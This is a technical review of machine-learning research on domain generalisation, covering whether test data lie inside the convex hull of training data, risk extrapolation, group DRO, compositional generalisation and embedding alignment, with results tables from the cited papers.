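Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures, using MNIST digits, CIFAR pictures and ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. They kept either a small patch from the centre of each picture or a shrunken version of the whole, and increased the number of pixels step by step. In every case the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially and was negligible long before the pictures reached full size. It fell more slowly for ImageNet than for MNIST, because patches of ImageNet photographs lie closer to a low-dimensional flat subspace.

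One objection is that a network classifies embeddings, not pixels, and that interpolation may happen in the embedding space. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" tests this by picking 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's embeddings at random and counting how many ImageNet test points lie inside the convex hull of the training points. It repeats the test with an untrained ResNet-18 and with a random linear projection of the pixels.

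| Embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |

The share of test points inside the hull in 30 dimensions is an upper limit on the share in all 512. If a test point is a weighted average of training points in every coordinate, the same weights work for any selection of coordinates, so leaving out coordinates can bring a point into the hull but never push it out. At most about 1% of test points therefore lie inside the full hull. The trained network's figures are slightly lower than the untrained network's, so training didn't bring test points into the hull.

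Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found every test image outside the sample hull in pixel space, in a 4,096-dimensional layer near the end of the network, and in the 64-dimensional layer after it. Yousefzadeh's follow-up, *Over-parameterization* (2022), notes that 64 is well below the 100 dimensions that Balestriero and colleagues name.

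Yousefzadeh uses these results to explain why a network needs more parameters than it takes to fit the training data. Many decision boundaries separate the training classes perfectly but continue differently outside the hull, where the test pictures are. A model with barely enough parameters can't change its boundary there without spoiling the fit inside. Extra parameters make such changes possible, but which continuation the model learns depends on the training procedure.

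Researchers often plot embeddings in two dimensions, which can hide the fact that a new domain lies outside the hull of the training domains. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others, and plotted them with eight popular methods, including t-SNE. In every plot, many corners appeared to be in the interior. As explained above, a linear projection can move points into the hull but not out of it. Methods such as t-SNE bend the space to keep close neighbours together and do not preserve the hull.

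### Distance instead of membership

These results concern sample hulls and involve no new domain, so they don't affect the risk bound for mixtures. They do show that membership of the sample hull can't explain why a model gets some test pictures right and others wrong, because practically all of the pictures are outside it.

Distance from the hull can distinguish between points that a membership test would simply classify as outside. The farthest CIFAR-10 test picture in Yousefzadeh's experiment was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels in both the training and test sets, the test pictures were again outside the hull but much farther away, and random points were farther still. In earlier work on MNIST, Yousefzadeh and Huang measured each test digit's distance to ten hulls, one for each class, in a 100-dimensional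 space. These distances alone could predict the right label for more than 98.5% of the digits.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied directly to Balestriero and colleagues. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed their 128-dimensional embeddings with an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. With four or eight numbers, the reconstructed embeddings preserved the original network's accuracy, and nearly all test points were inside the hull in this compressed space.

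With 16 numbers per picture, about half the test points were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor of whether the network classified a picture correctly. Being inside the hull helped in some cases, but not reliably. For some measures of distance, the simpler networks trained on CIFAR-10 didn't fit the pattern, though they were also poor classifiers.

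The two papers don't contradict each other on the facts. An autoencoder can straighten a curve, which changes the hull of the data. For example, a new point on a circle between two training points is outside the polygon that the training points form in the plane, but if the coordinate is the angle, it is inside the interval between them. Yousefzadeh writes that the ResNet's layers contain no trace of a low-dimensional surface on which the network interpolates, but a hull test in the original 64 coordinates couldn't detect a curved surface. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the dispute over interpolation as a proxy for whether networks understand anything, and blames some of the confusion on the lack of shared terms.

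Barbiero and colleagues' warning about sparse regions inside a hull also applies to training points arranged in a circle, an example that *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses. A nearest-neighbour distance would classify the empty centre as unfamiliar and a new point on the circle as familiar. Hull membership gets both wrong, because the centre lies inside the hull and the new point lies outside it.

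### A few centroids in a large space

The problem of high dimensions remains when domains replace samples. If five source domains are each represented by a mean embedding in a 512-dimensional space, the five points span at most a four-dimensional flat subspace, so their hull has zero volume. A target centroid can lie inside the hull only if it agrees with that subspace exactly in the other 508 directions, which won't happen unless something forces it to.

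Even a target that is a mixture of the sources would fail the test in practice. Its true mean is in the centroid hull, but a researcher can only estimate that mean from a finite number of pictures. If each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 1,000 pictures misses the true mean by about √(512/1000), or 0.7. More than 99% of the squared error is perpendicular to the four-dimensional subspace that contains the hull.

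*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "extrapolation" for points outside the hull but within the flat subspace that contains the data, and "hyperpolation" for points outside that subspace, where it predicts models will do worse. In these terms, nearly every new domain requires hyperpolation. Krueger and colleagues argue, without using centroids, that generalising across domains also requires extrapolation because domains can differ in many attributes at once.

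The reply is right that Balestriero and colleagues' theorem and experiments are about samples, but testing whether a target lies inside the hull is at least as useless when the hull is built from a handful of centroids. Any information must come from the target's distance to the hull or its projection onto the centroids' subspace, and these can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose the photograph centroid is at (0, 0, 0) and the painting centroid is at (4, 0, 0), so their hull is the segment between them. A cartoon centroid at (2, 0, 3) projects to the midpoint of the segment but is 3 units away from it. A sketch centroid at (5, 0, 0) projects to a point outside the segment but is only 1 unit away. Sorting targets by projection, as some studies of materials data do, would rank the cartoons as the safer case, while sorting by distance would favour the sketches.

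### Newer models and graded measures

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used graded measures instead of repeating the ResNet-18 test. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that a hull test classifies most points as out-of-distribution in high dimensions. Engineers also use hulls as trust regions for an optimiser. For this use, *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues as a reason why the plain hull may be too conservative.

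*Mochi* (2026) computes the distance from each class centroid to the hull of the other centroids in the embeddings of AnyGraph, a model for network data. It uses all the dimensions for this calculation and a two-dimensional projection only for display. On three datasets, several centroids were very close to the hull. These are centroids of classes, not domains, but the result shows that some centroids can be close to a hull with zero volume while others are far away.

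A test on models that predict the forces between atoms shows how informative a graded score can be. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) compares two models with the same architecture, one trained on the OMat24 dataset and the other on both OMat24 and SMAX. On SMAX, the first model's score flagged 28.9% of atoms as extrapolation, while the second model's flagged 3.0%. The first model's average force error was 0.123 eV/Å for atoms below the extrapolation boundary and 8.4 eV/Å for atoms above it, though a few extreme cases account for part of the gap. The score ranked errors much better on the unfamiliar SMAX data, where its rank correlation with error was 0.638, than on validation data from OMat24, where it was 0.285.

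*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Balestriero co-authored, studies the embeddings of DINOv2, a widely used vision model. It doesn't test hull membership, but it proposes a geometry that would help explain why new inputs are outside the hull. It hypothesises that the embedding of an image patch is a sum of several convex mixtures. One mixture might represent the animal, such as a rabbit, and another its colour, such as brown. If the training data contained only brown rabbits and white foxes, a white rabbit would be outside the hull of their embeddings, even though the data included both rabbits and white animals.

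Distance also has limits as a predictor. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) consider a model trained on points from a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and tested on one with sides of length 1 + δ. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is about δ√d. With δ = 0.1 and d = 100, the distance is about 1, and fewer than one test point in 10,000 is inside the training cube. A bound that adds this distance to the training error cannot approach zero, however much data the model gets.

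Adcock and colleagues prove that the error outside the training region approaches zero for certain holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to be described by a power series around every point. The main condition is that later coordinates affect the function less and less, so that even large moves along them change its value little. In experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with the equations of fluid flow, neural networks' error on distant test data kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than their error on familiar data.

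## The view that models can reach beyond the hull

Training domains also show how conditions can vary, and a learner could use this to prepare for more extreme domains, such as cartoons with even less fine texture than paintings. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues turn this idea into a training method. They assume that new domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from each other, though perhaps by more.

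### Preparing for every mixture

The method extends robust optimisation, in which a researcher specifies a set of possible test domains and trains the model to minimise its risk on the worst of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the case where this set is the mixture hull. No mixture has a higher risk than the worst source, so group DRO minimises the largest source risk. If a model has risks of 0.1 and 0.3 on two sources, its worst risk over the hull is 0.3.

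Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using data with misleading shortcuts. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. The other tasks were recognising hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another in MultiNLI, where words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

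| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the loss was close to zero on every group and group DRO had almost nothing to minimise. Stopping early prevents this, and so does a strong penalty on large weights, at least for the two image tasks. Early stopping did not help ERM, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7%.

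Every group in these tests also appeared in training, so the gains show robustness to changed proportions inside the hull.

### Letting the weights go negative

Krueger and colleagues enlarge the set of test domains by allowing negative weights. In minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), the weights on the m source risks must still sum to one, but each can be as low as a chosen number λ. The training objective is to minimise

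max Σ wᵢRᵢ = (1 − mλ) · max Rᵢ + λ · Σ Rᵢ.

This is group DRO when λ = 0. When λ = −1 and the risks are 0.1 and 0.3, the worst-case weights are −1 on the first source and 2 on the second, which gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The risk rises by 0.2 from the first source to the second, and another step of the same size brings it to 0.5.

A model with a risk of 0.32 on both sources does worse than the first model on each, but its MM-REx objective is only 0.32 because it has no difference in risk to magnify. The method can therefore favour more equal training risks even when they are higher. As λ becomes more negative, the method comes closer to requiring all the risks to be equal.

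A second version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks directly. It minimises

β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σ Rᵢ.

The risks 0.1 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.01 and a sum of 0.4, while the equal risks have a variance of zero and a sum of 0.64. The model with equal risks therefore has the lower V-REx objective if β is more than 24. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx.

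Their main demonstration uses Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. Every digit is red or green. A green digit has an 80% or 90% chance of belonging to the higher class in the two training domains, but only a 10% chance in the test domain. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, because some labels are deliberately wrong. A model that relies on colour will therefore do better in training than one that relies on shape, but will misclassify most digits in the test domain.

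The test domain is an exact extrapolation of the training domains. With a weight of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain, the rate at which colour matches the label is 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, as in the test domain. Since the domains differ only in how colour relates to the label, applying the same weights to any model's training risks gives its test risk. A model that uses only colour has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in training, so its test error is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. A model that uses only shape has an error rate of 0.25 in every domain.

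V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the test domain and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. A network that couldn't use colour, because it was trained on grey digits, reached 73.0%.

However, the experimenters tuned these methods on the test domain. When they chose settings using source data, following the protocol of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the advantage disappeared. Averaged over held-out domains, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0% on Colored MNIST, and 85.8% and 85.7% on PACS. On OfficeHome, another image benchmark, V-REx was slightly worse, with 66.7% against 67.5%.

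### When equal risks are the wrong goal

In theory, equal risks across domains can reveal what causes the label. Krueger and colleagues prove this for a linear system in which the inputs include all the causes of the label and the domains arise from interventions that fix one input at a chosen value. If a model gives an input the wrong weight, its risk is a quadratic function of the value at which that input is fixed. At most two values can make this risk equal to the risk without the intervention, so three different interventions on each input are enough to expose any error. With 10 inputs, that means 30 domains, whereas a typical PACS experiment has three source domains.

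The argument assumes that the right model is equally accurate everywhere. If one hospital's diagnoses are less reliable than another's, even a perfect model has a higher measured risk at that hospital, and the penalty pushes training away from that model. In a simulation, one variable caused the target and another was an effect of it. When the noise in the target varied between domains, a model could equalise the risks only by ignoring the cause and inferring the target from its effect.

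Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an earlier method that searches for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, did much better than risk extrapolation. In one of these simulations, the mean squared error in the weights on non-causal inputs was 0.1 for IRM and 19.2 for risk extrapolation.

When the penalty starts also matters. Once a network has memorised its training data, all its risks are near zero and therefore nearly equal, so the penalty has no useful effect, much as with group DRO. If the penalty starts too early, the network learns to make the same prediction for every input. On Colored MNIST, the penalty worked best when it started after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise examples.

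Negative weights can also describe impossible domains. If a kind of picture makes up 1% of photographs and 10% of paintings, a weight of 2 on photographs and −1 on paintings gives it a probability of −8%. The risk can still be calculated, but no real dataset could have this distribution, so the method may guard against a domain that cannot exist.

### The cost of extrapolation

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, ask how much harder learning becomes when negative weights are allowed. They argue that a single round of training and testing can't answer this because, with or without negative weights, the worst target comes from a list with one entry for each source. They therefore study a repeated game.

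In each round, a player chooses a model and an opponent then chooses weights on the source domains. The player's loss is the model's risk on that weighted combination of domains. After T rounds, the player's regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

When the weights must be non-negative, no strategy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log T. ERM achieves this rate if the player retrains in each round on all the domains seen so far. So even a player who knows that every new domain will be a mixture of the sources can't guarantee a better rate than ERM.

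Negative weights make the problem much harder to compute. The theory assumes that each source's loss is strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Mixing losses with positive weights preserves this shape, but subtracting one loss from another can create several low points. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that making regret grow more slowly than linearly is then NP-hard, even if the opponent must fix all the weights before the game starts. An efficient strategy would also give an efficient way to approximate the largest set of unconnected points in a network, which is intractable unless P = NP.

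The effect on the number of rounds needed is more modest. Regret must grow at least as fast as √T, and a version of ERM with random noise achieves this rate if it has a solver for the non-convex problem. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the average regret is about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 for mixtures.

If the opponent can react to each move, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks. But the proof of this depends on impossible domains. In one instance, the two sources have losses β² and β⁴ + β²/2, where β is the model's only parameter, and the opponent uses weights of 2 and −1. A player who always chooses β = 0 has zero loss but a regret of 10 per round, because β = 2 would have given a loss of −10. The losses in the example are squared errors, which can't be negative on real data. The proof of NP-hardness doesn't need negative losses.

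Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that reweighting the sources is probably a poor description of how real domains differ, because pooled training, with noise where needed, is optimal in both versions of their game but often fails on new domains in practice. Their theorems also concern the worst sequence of domains, so they don't rule out success in particular cases, such as transformers that generalise across the span of their training tasks.

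### Unseen combinations of known factors

Another approach makes assumptions about how each input is built. For example, a picture might show two balls on a black background, each either low (0) or high (1), so (1, 0) means that only the first ball is high. If training covers (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the missing corner (1, 1) is outside the triangle formed by these points but in their affine hull, with weights of −1, 1 and 1.

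If the balls never overlap, the picture is the sum of one image for each ball, so the same weights work on the pixels. Adding the picture with only the first ball high to the picture with only the second ball high, then subtracting the picture with both low, gives a picture with both balls high. Applying these weights to the distributions would not help, because none of the three training domains contains a picture with both balls high. A model can reach beyond the hull by separating the balls within each picture, which mixing whole domains can't do.

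In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove a version in which the model must learn the factors itself. The model is an autoencoder with an additive decoder, which rebuilds the picture from a few numbers by producing an image for each block of numbers and adding the images together.

An additive decoder can produce the right picture for every combination of factor values that each occurred in training, even if they never occurred together. The paper calls this Cartesian-product extrapolation. It holds if the true process is also additive and sufficiently nonlinear, the training data form one connected region of factor values, the model reconstructs the training pictures perfectly, and some technical conditions are met.

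In the experiment, the heights of the balls varied continuously, but no training picture had both balls in the upper half. On the missing pictures, the rank correlation between learned and true heights was 89.5% for the additive model and 73.7% for one with an ordinary decoder. The training region is L-shaped, so half of the missing quarter lies inside its convex hull. The theorem covers both halves equally, so the hull doesn't mark any boundary here.

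The result depends on additivity, which fails when one ball hides part of the other, because the pixel values are no longer a sum of each ball's contribution. The additive model recovered the factors less well when Lachapelle and colleagues trained it on disconnected regions. Some combinations of factors may also be impossible in reality, in which case the decoder can produce pictures of things that don't exist.

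In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) allow objects to overlap if the model has the correct rule for combining them. Every value of each factor must also appear in training, and every part of a partly hidden object must be visible in some picture. They gave networks the position, shape, size and colour of two simple objects and trained them to draw the picture. In the training data, one object stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied.

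A network with the combination rule built in had an R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 on all combinations. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.500 on all combinations, which is worse than always drawing the average picture.

When some positions were missing from the training data, the errors appeared exactly at those positions. When parts of the rear shape were always hidden, the overall R² fell to 0.589. But a different way of handling transparency still gave an R² of 0.979 even though it violated the theorem's conditions, so those conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

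These results concern generating pictures, whereas a classifier has to interpret them. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) show that an additive decoder can generate a picture of a new combination correctly while the encoder, which has seen only familiar combinations, infers the wrong factors from it. To fix this, they recombine the factors of training pictures, have the decoder generate a picture of the new combination, and penalise the encoder if it doesn't recover the same factors. They prove that, with this extra loss, the whole model generalises to unseen combinations.

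For domain generalisation, the natural factors are class and style. A model trained on photographed guitars and sketched horses might recognise a sketched guitar. Researchers have also tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on unseen pairs of this kind. But the usual PACS test leaves a whole style, such as sketches, out of training, not just one combination of class and style. The theorems give no guarantee there because they require every factor value to appear in training.

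### A known example plus a known difference

Transduction can extend the range of a single factor by describing a new input as a known example plus a known difference. Suppose that a material is described by one number x, that some property equals x², and that training covers x from 0 to 10. The value 12 is out of range, but it can be written as 8 + 4. The property is then

(8 + 4)² = 8² + 2 × 8 × 4 + 4² = 144.

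Each term multiplies a factor that depends only on the known example by a factor that depends only on the difference. Training includes 8 as a starting point with differences of up to 2, and 4 as a difference from starting points of up to 6. Only the combination of 8 and 4 is new, so transduction turns extrapolation into another missing-corner problem.

In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to materials and molecules. During training, their model predicts a material's property from another material with a lower value and the difference between their descriptions. For a new material, it picks a training example whose difference from the new material closely matches a difference seen in training. For instance, it predicted the stiffness of B₄ReU starting from BiHoPd, because the difference between BiHoPd and B₄ReU resembled the difference between BiDyPd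 and B₄ReTh in the training data.

The researchers held out the 5% of samples with the highest values of each property. The share of these samples that the model identified was three times that of other methods for materials and 2.5 times for molecules. Its average error was the lowest on 10 of 12 materials tasks and all four molecule tasks, though some of the margins were tiny.

| Property | Error of the best alternative | Error with transduction |
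|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, AFLOW data (GPa) | 59.25 | 47.4 |
| Band gap, AFLOW data (eV) | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| FreeSolv, a property of molecules in water | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Elastic anisotropy, Materials Project data | 60.0 | 59.8 |

The gains are in predicting output values beyond the training range. A material with a record stiffness can have a fairly ordinary composition, and Segal and colleagues note that materials held out for their unusual composition often lie within the training distribution. Their results therefore don't show that the method works on inputs outside the sample hull.

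The method depends on the assumption that the effect of a difference combines with the starting point in the same way beyond the training range as within it. If the property in the example stopped rising at x = 10, the correct answer for 12 would be 100, but the method would still predict 144, and the mistake could not be detected from the training data. The method is also unjustified when no training example is a familiar difference away from the new input.

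### Work in 2026 on generalising beyond invariance

IRM and risk extrapolation both look for a rule that predicts the label equally well in every domain. Two papers from 2026 drop this requirement. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) split prediction into two steps. The model first infers a hidden variable from the input, then predicts the label from both. Only the second step has to stay the same across domains.

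Their example is a panel of people answering moral questions. Suppose 90% of consequentialists and 10% of deontologists would answer yes to some question. If the panel is 70% consequentialists and 30% deontologists, 66% of the answers are yes. If it is 20% consequentialists and 80% deontologists, 26% are. The best prediction changes even though each type of person answers the same way on both panels.

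The training data, however, show only the 66%. The same figure would result if both types said yes 66% of the time. In that case, the new panel would also give 66%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore consider all the splits that fit the source data and minimise the worst risk over the targets that these splits allow. To make the search manageable, they assume both steps are simple functions of a pretrained network's embeddings.

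On the version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and label reverses, the new method reached 76% accuracy, while ERM, IRM, group DRO and V-REx all scored around 10%. V-REx had reached 68.7% when it was tuned on the test domain. On PACS and OfficeHome, where the second step is only approximately constant, the new method was competitive with existing ones.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the whole prediction rule vary between domains. The method trains a separate classifier for each source domain, then averages the classifiers' scores, giving more weight to sources whose style is closer to the target's. For camera-trap pictures from a cloudy forest, it would rely mostly on classifiers trained on pictures from other forests. Jiang and colleagues report gains on camera-trap and satellite pictures.

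This method goes beyond invariance but stays within the hull of the source classifiers, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. It also needs unlabelled pictures from the target, which domain generalisation normally rules out. Its guarantee assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules, and requires sources close to the target. One term in the error bound shrinks very slowly as sources are added. If styles vary in five dimensions and the number of sources averaged stays fixed, halving that term takes 32 times as many source domains.

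## How constraints on embeddings and inputs change the region

The same set of photographs and paintings can span a large region with one encoder and a very small one with another. Designers also restrict embeddings and inputs directly, for example by scaling every embedding to the same length. These choices change which new domains fall inside the convex hull, sometimes without changing how well a model performs on them.

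### Embeddings of equal length

Many networks divide each embedding by its length, which places every picture on a sphere of radius 1. The convex hull then describes the space between training points poorly. A weighted average of two or more different unit vectors is always shorter than 1 because the vectors point in different directions, so no unit vector lies in the hull of other unit vectors. A test for membership in the hull of the training embeddings would therefore put every new picture outside unless its embedding exactly matched a training picture's, even in two dimensions with a billion training pictures.

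On the unit circle, a source embedding at 0 degrees is the point (1, 0), and one at 60 degrees is (0.5, 0.866). Their midpoint, (0.75, 0.433), has length 0.866, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees. That point lies between the sources on the circle, but writing it as a weighted sum of them requires a weight of 0.577 on each. The weights sum to 1.15 rather than 1, so the point is outside the sources' convex hull.

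The remedy is to keep the weights non-negative but let them sum to any value. This produces a cone that starts at the origin, and the part of the cone on the sphere is the spherical hull. In the example, the hull is the arc from 0 to 60 degrees. The point at 90 degrees remains outside because its weights would be −0.58 and 1.15, and the first is negative.

The cone also suits the classifiers usually used with unit-length embeddings. These store one unit vector per class, called a prototype, and choose the class whose prototype has the largest dot product with the embedding. If "horse" scores above "guitar" on each of several embeddings, it also scores higher on any sum of them with non-negative weights, and rescaling the sum to unit length doesn't change the order. So if the classifier labels every embedding in a set "horse", it gives the same label to their entire spherical hull.

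Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of high dimensions, though. The cone of five source directions spans at most five of 512 dimensions, only one more than their ordinary hull, so almost every target direction is still outside it. The cone can also be too large. For three sources in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, it is the whole plane, so every direction counts as inside.

The mixture hull needs no such adjustment, because a mixture of distributions on the sphere is still a distribution on the sphere. A domain's centroid, however, is the average of its unit vectors, so it lies inside the sphere, closer to the centre the more those vectors spread out. A target's centroid can therefore fall in the ordinary centroid hull even though none of its images falls in the sample hull.

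*HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to use this geometry. Its loss pulls each picture's embedding towards the prototype of its class, whichever domain the picture comes from, and pushes the prototypes apart. After each picture, the method averages the prototype (weight 0.95) with the new embedding (weight 0.05) and rescales the result to length 1, the same operation used to find the point at 30 degrees.

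Bai and colleagues prove their guarantee in two steps. They first show that if the average dot product between the training embeddings and their prototypes is at least 1 − a, the embeddings of a class differ between source domains, along any one direction, by at most a multiple of the cube root of a, plus terms that depend on the number of examples and the flexibility of the network. They then combine this with a 2021 theorem by Ye and colleagues, which bounds how much the model's loss on the worst possible domain can exceed its loss on the worst source. That theorem applies only to "learnable" problems, roughly those where features that separate the classes and stay stable across the sources also stay stable across all other domains.

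The guarantee doesn't mention a hull, but the learnability assumption plays the same role by excluding targets that vary in ways the sources don't. The bound is very loose. It raises the variation between sources to the power α²/(α + d)², where d is the dimension of the embedding and α is a positive constant. The experiments on PACS use d = 512. If α = 1, a variation of 0.01 then becomes 0.99998, so reducing the variation would hardly change the bound.

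HYPO's measured gains are much clearer than its theory. With a ResNet-50 network, HYPO averaged 88.0% accuracy on the unseen domains of PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM. The figures were 71.7% and 67.6% on OfficeHome, and 78.2% and 77.5% on VLCS. Bai and colleagues also found much smaller distances between pairs of source domains with HYPO than with ERM. For the unseen cartoons, they show only a two-dimensional UMAP plot, which doesn't preserve convex hulls.

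### Making the sources alike

HYPO aligns the domains class by class. Other methods align whole domains, which reduces ε, the largest distance between sources in the risk bound. If the alignment is perfect, ε is zero and the mixture hull shrinks to a single distribution. A target is then inside the hull only if its embeddings have exactly that distribution. Mixtures of the sources still meet this condition, but training does not ensure that other domains will. An encoder that has learned to embed photographs and paintings alike may map line sketches anywhere in the embedding space, because it was never trained on them.

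A classifier can make errors even when the target lies inside the region. Suppose half of the source pictures show horses and half show guitars, while 90% of the target pictures show horses. If the target's embeddings have the same distribution as the sources', a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sources labels half of the target pictures "horse", so at least 40% of the target pictures get the wrong label.

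Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, prove a general version of this trade-off:

d(source labels, target labels) ≤ √(source loss) + d(source embeddings, target embeddings) + √(target loss).

Here d is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, and the sources are pooled. In the example, the left side is about 0.65. If the source loss and the distance between the embeddings are both zero, the target loss must be at least 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 4. This is consistent with the risk bound, because when embeddings match but class proportions don't, the rule linking embeddings to labels must differ between the domains, so the term for label mismatch is large.

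Phung and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invariance. "General" invariance requires one classifier to work well on all the sources. They prove that training for this pushes the classes as far apart as possible, which widens the region the source embeddings cover and may make an unseen domain more likely to overlap it. "Compressed" invariance also requires the sources to have identical embeddings, which narrows the region.

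Compression also makes the source loss easier to estimate. Phung and colleagues show that when the sources are aligned, the loss on a finite training set is a more reliable estimate of the true loss on the sources. This is a reason for alignment that doesn't depend on ε in the risk bound, but it concerns the sources, not the target. They conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between too little alignment and too much.

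### What an encoder discards

Information about the domain can also disappear without any alignment. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) study networks trained on a single domain, such as chest X-rays. Because every training picture is an X-ray, knowing that a picture is one doesn't help to identify the disease. They prove that the embedding retains no information about the features that mark the domain, assuming that these features are independent of those that mark the class and that training compresses each picture as far as correct labels allow.

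A picture from a completely different domain could land among the training embeddings. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well detectors flagged foreign inputs. For a network trained on medical images, the false-positive rate was 53% at a true-positive rate of 95%, even though the foreign inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST.

They also compared fine-tuned and frozen networks across several single-domain datasets, using the same measure.

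| Network | Inputs from another domain | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet, fine-tuned on the single domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Pretrained DINOv2, frozen | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The frozen network retains features that distinguish domains but lacks those that distinguish classes within a narrow field. Yang and colleagues therefore first use the frozen features to reject inputs from other domains, then use the fine-tuned features to look for new classes.

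The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because an embedding may carry no information about how domain features vary among X-rays and still respond strongly to values no X-ray has. The results concern detection, not accuracy on new domains. But they give reason for caution about hulls in embedding space, since a domain may lie inside one only because the encoder has discarded whatever made it different.

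With several source domains, an encoder may discard features that are useful in some domains but not in all. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) consider an encoder that maximises information about the label minus a penalty for each pair of domains that can be told apart within a class. Each new domain adds penalties and removes none, so the best achievable score cannot rise. If the best encoder makes the domains exactly alike for every set of sources, its information about the label cannot rise either.

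One example has four domains and a label Y that is +1 or −1. In two domains, a feature X₁ equals the label and another feature, X₂, is noise. In the other two, X₂ equals the label and X₁ is noise. An encoder that must treat all four domains alike can't keep X₁ as it is, because X₁ always matches the label in the first pair of domains but not in the second.

However, the example is weaker than it looks. If the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal odds, the sum X₁ + X₂ has the same distribution, given the label, in all four domains, so it is invariant. Half the time the sum is +2 or −2, which reveals the label. Otherwise it is zero, and the predictor has to guess. This gives 75% accuracy, the most any predictor can achieve without knowing which pair of domains the input came from. Invariance here removes information about the domain, which can help only if the input contains it.

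Nguyen and colleagues designed their method, MESSI, to use such clues. It has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that assigns each picture to a mix of them. Each expert aligns only the domains and classes that the router sends to it. They tested MESSI on digits that varied in rotation and in how well colour predicted the label, raising the number of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training pictures fixed. They compared it with CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of all domains' embeddings.

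| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 17 sources |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest alignment | 71.96% | 69.38% |
| CORAL, strongest alignment | 67.69% | 59.78% |
| MESSI | 75.31% | 73.45% |

All the methods got worse as the last sources were added, which isn't surprising because each domain then supplied fewer images and the domains varied more. But CORAL's drop grew steadily with alignment strength, from 2.6 to 7.9 points, as one would expect if alignment discards useful features.

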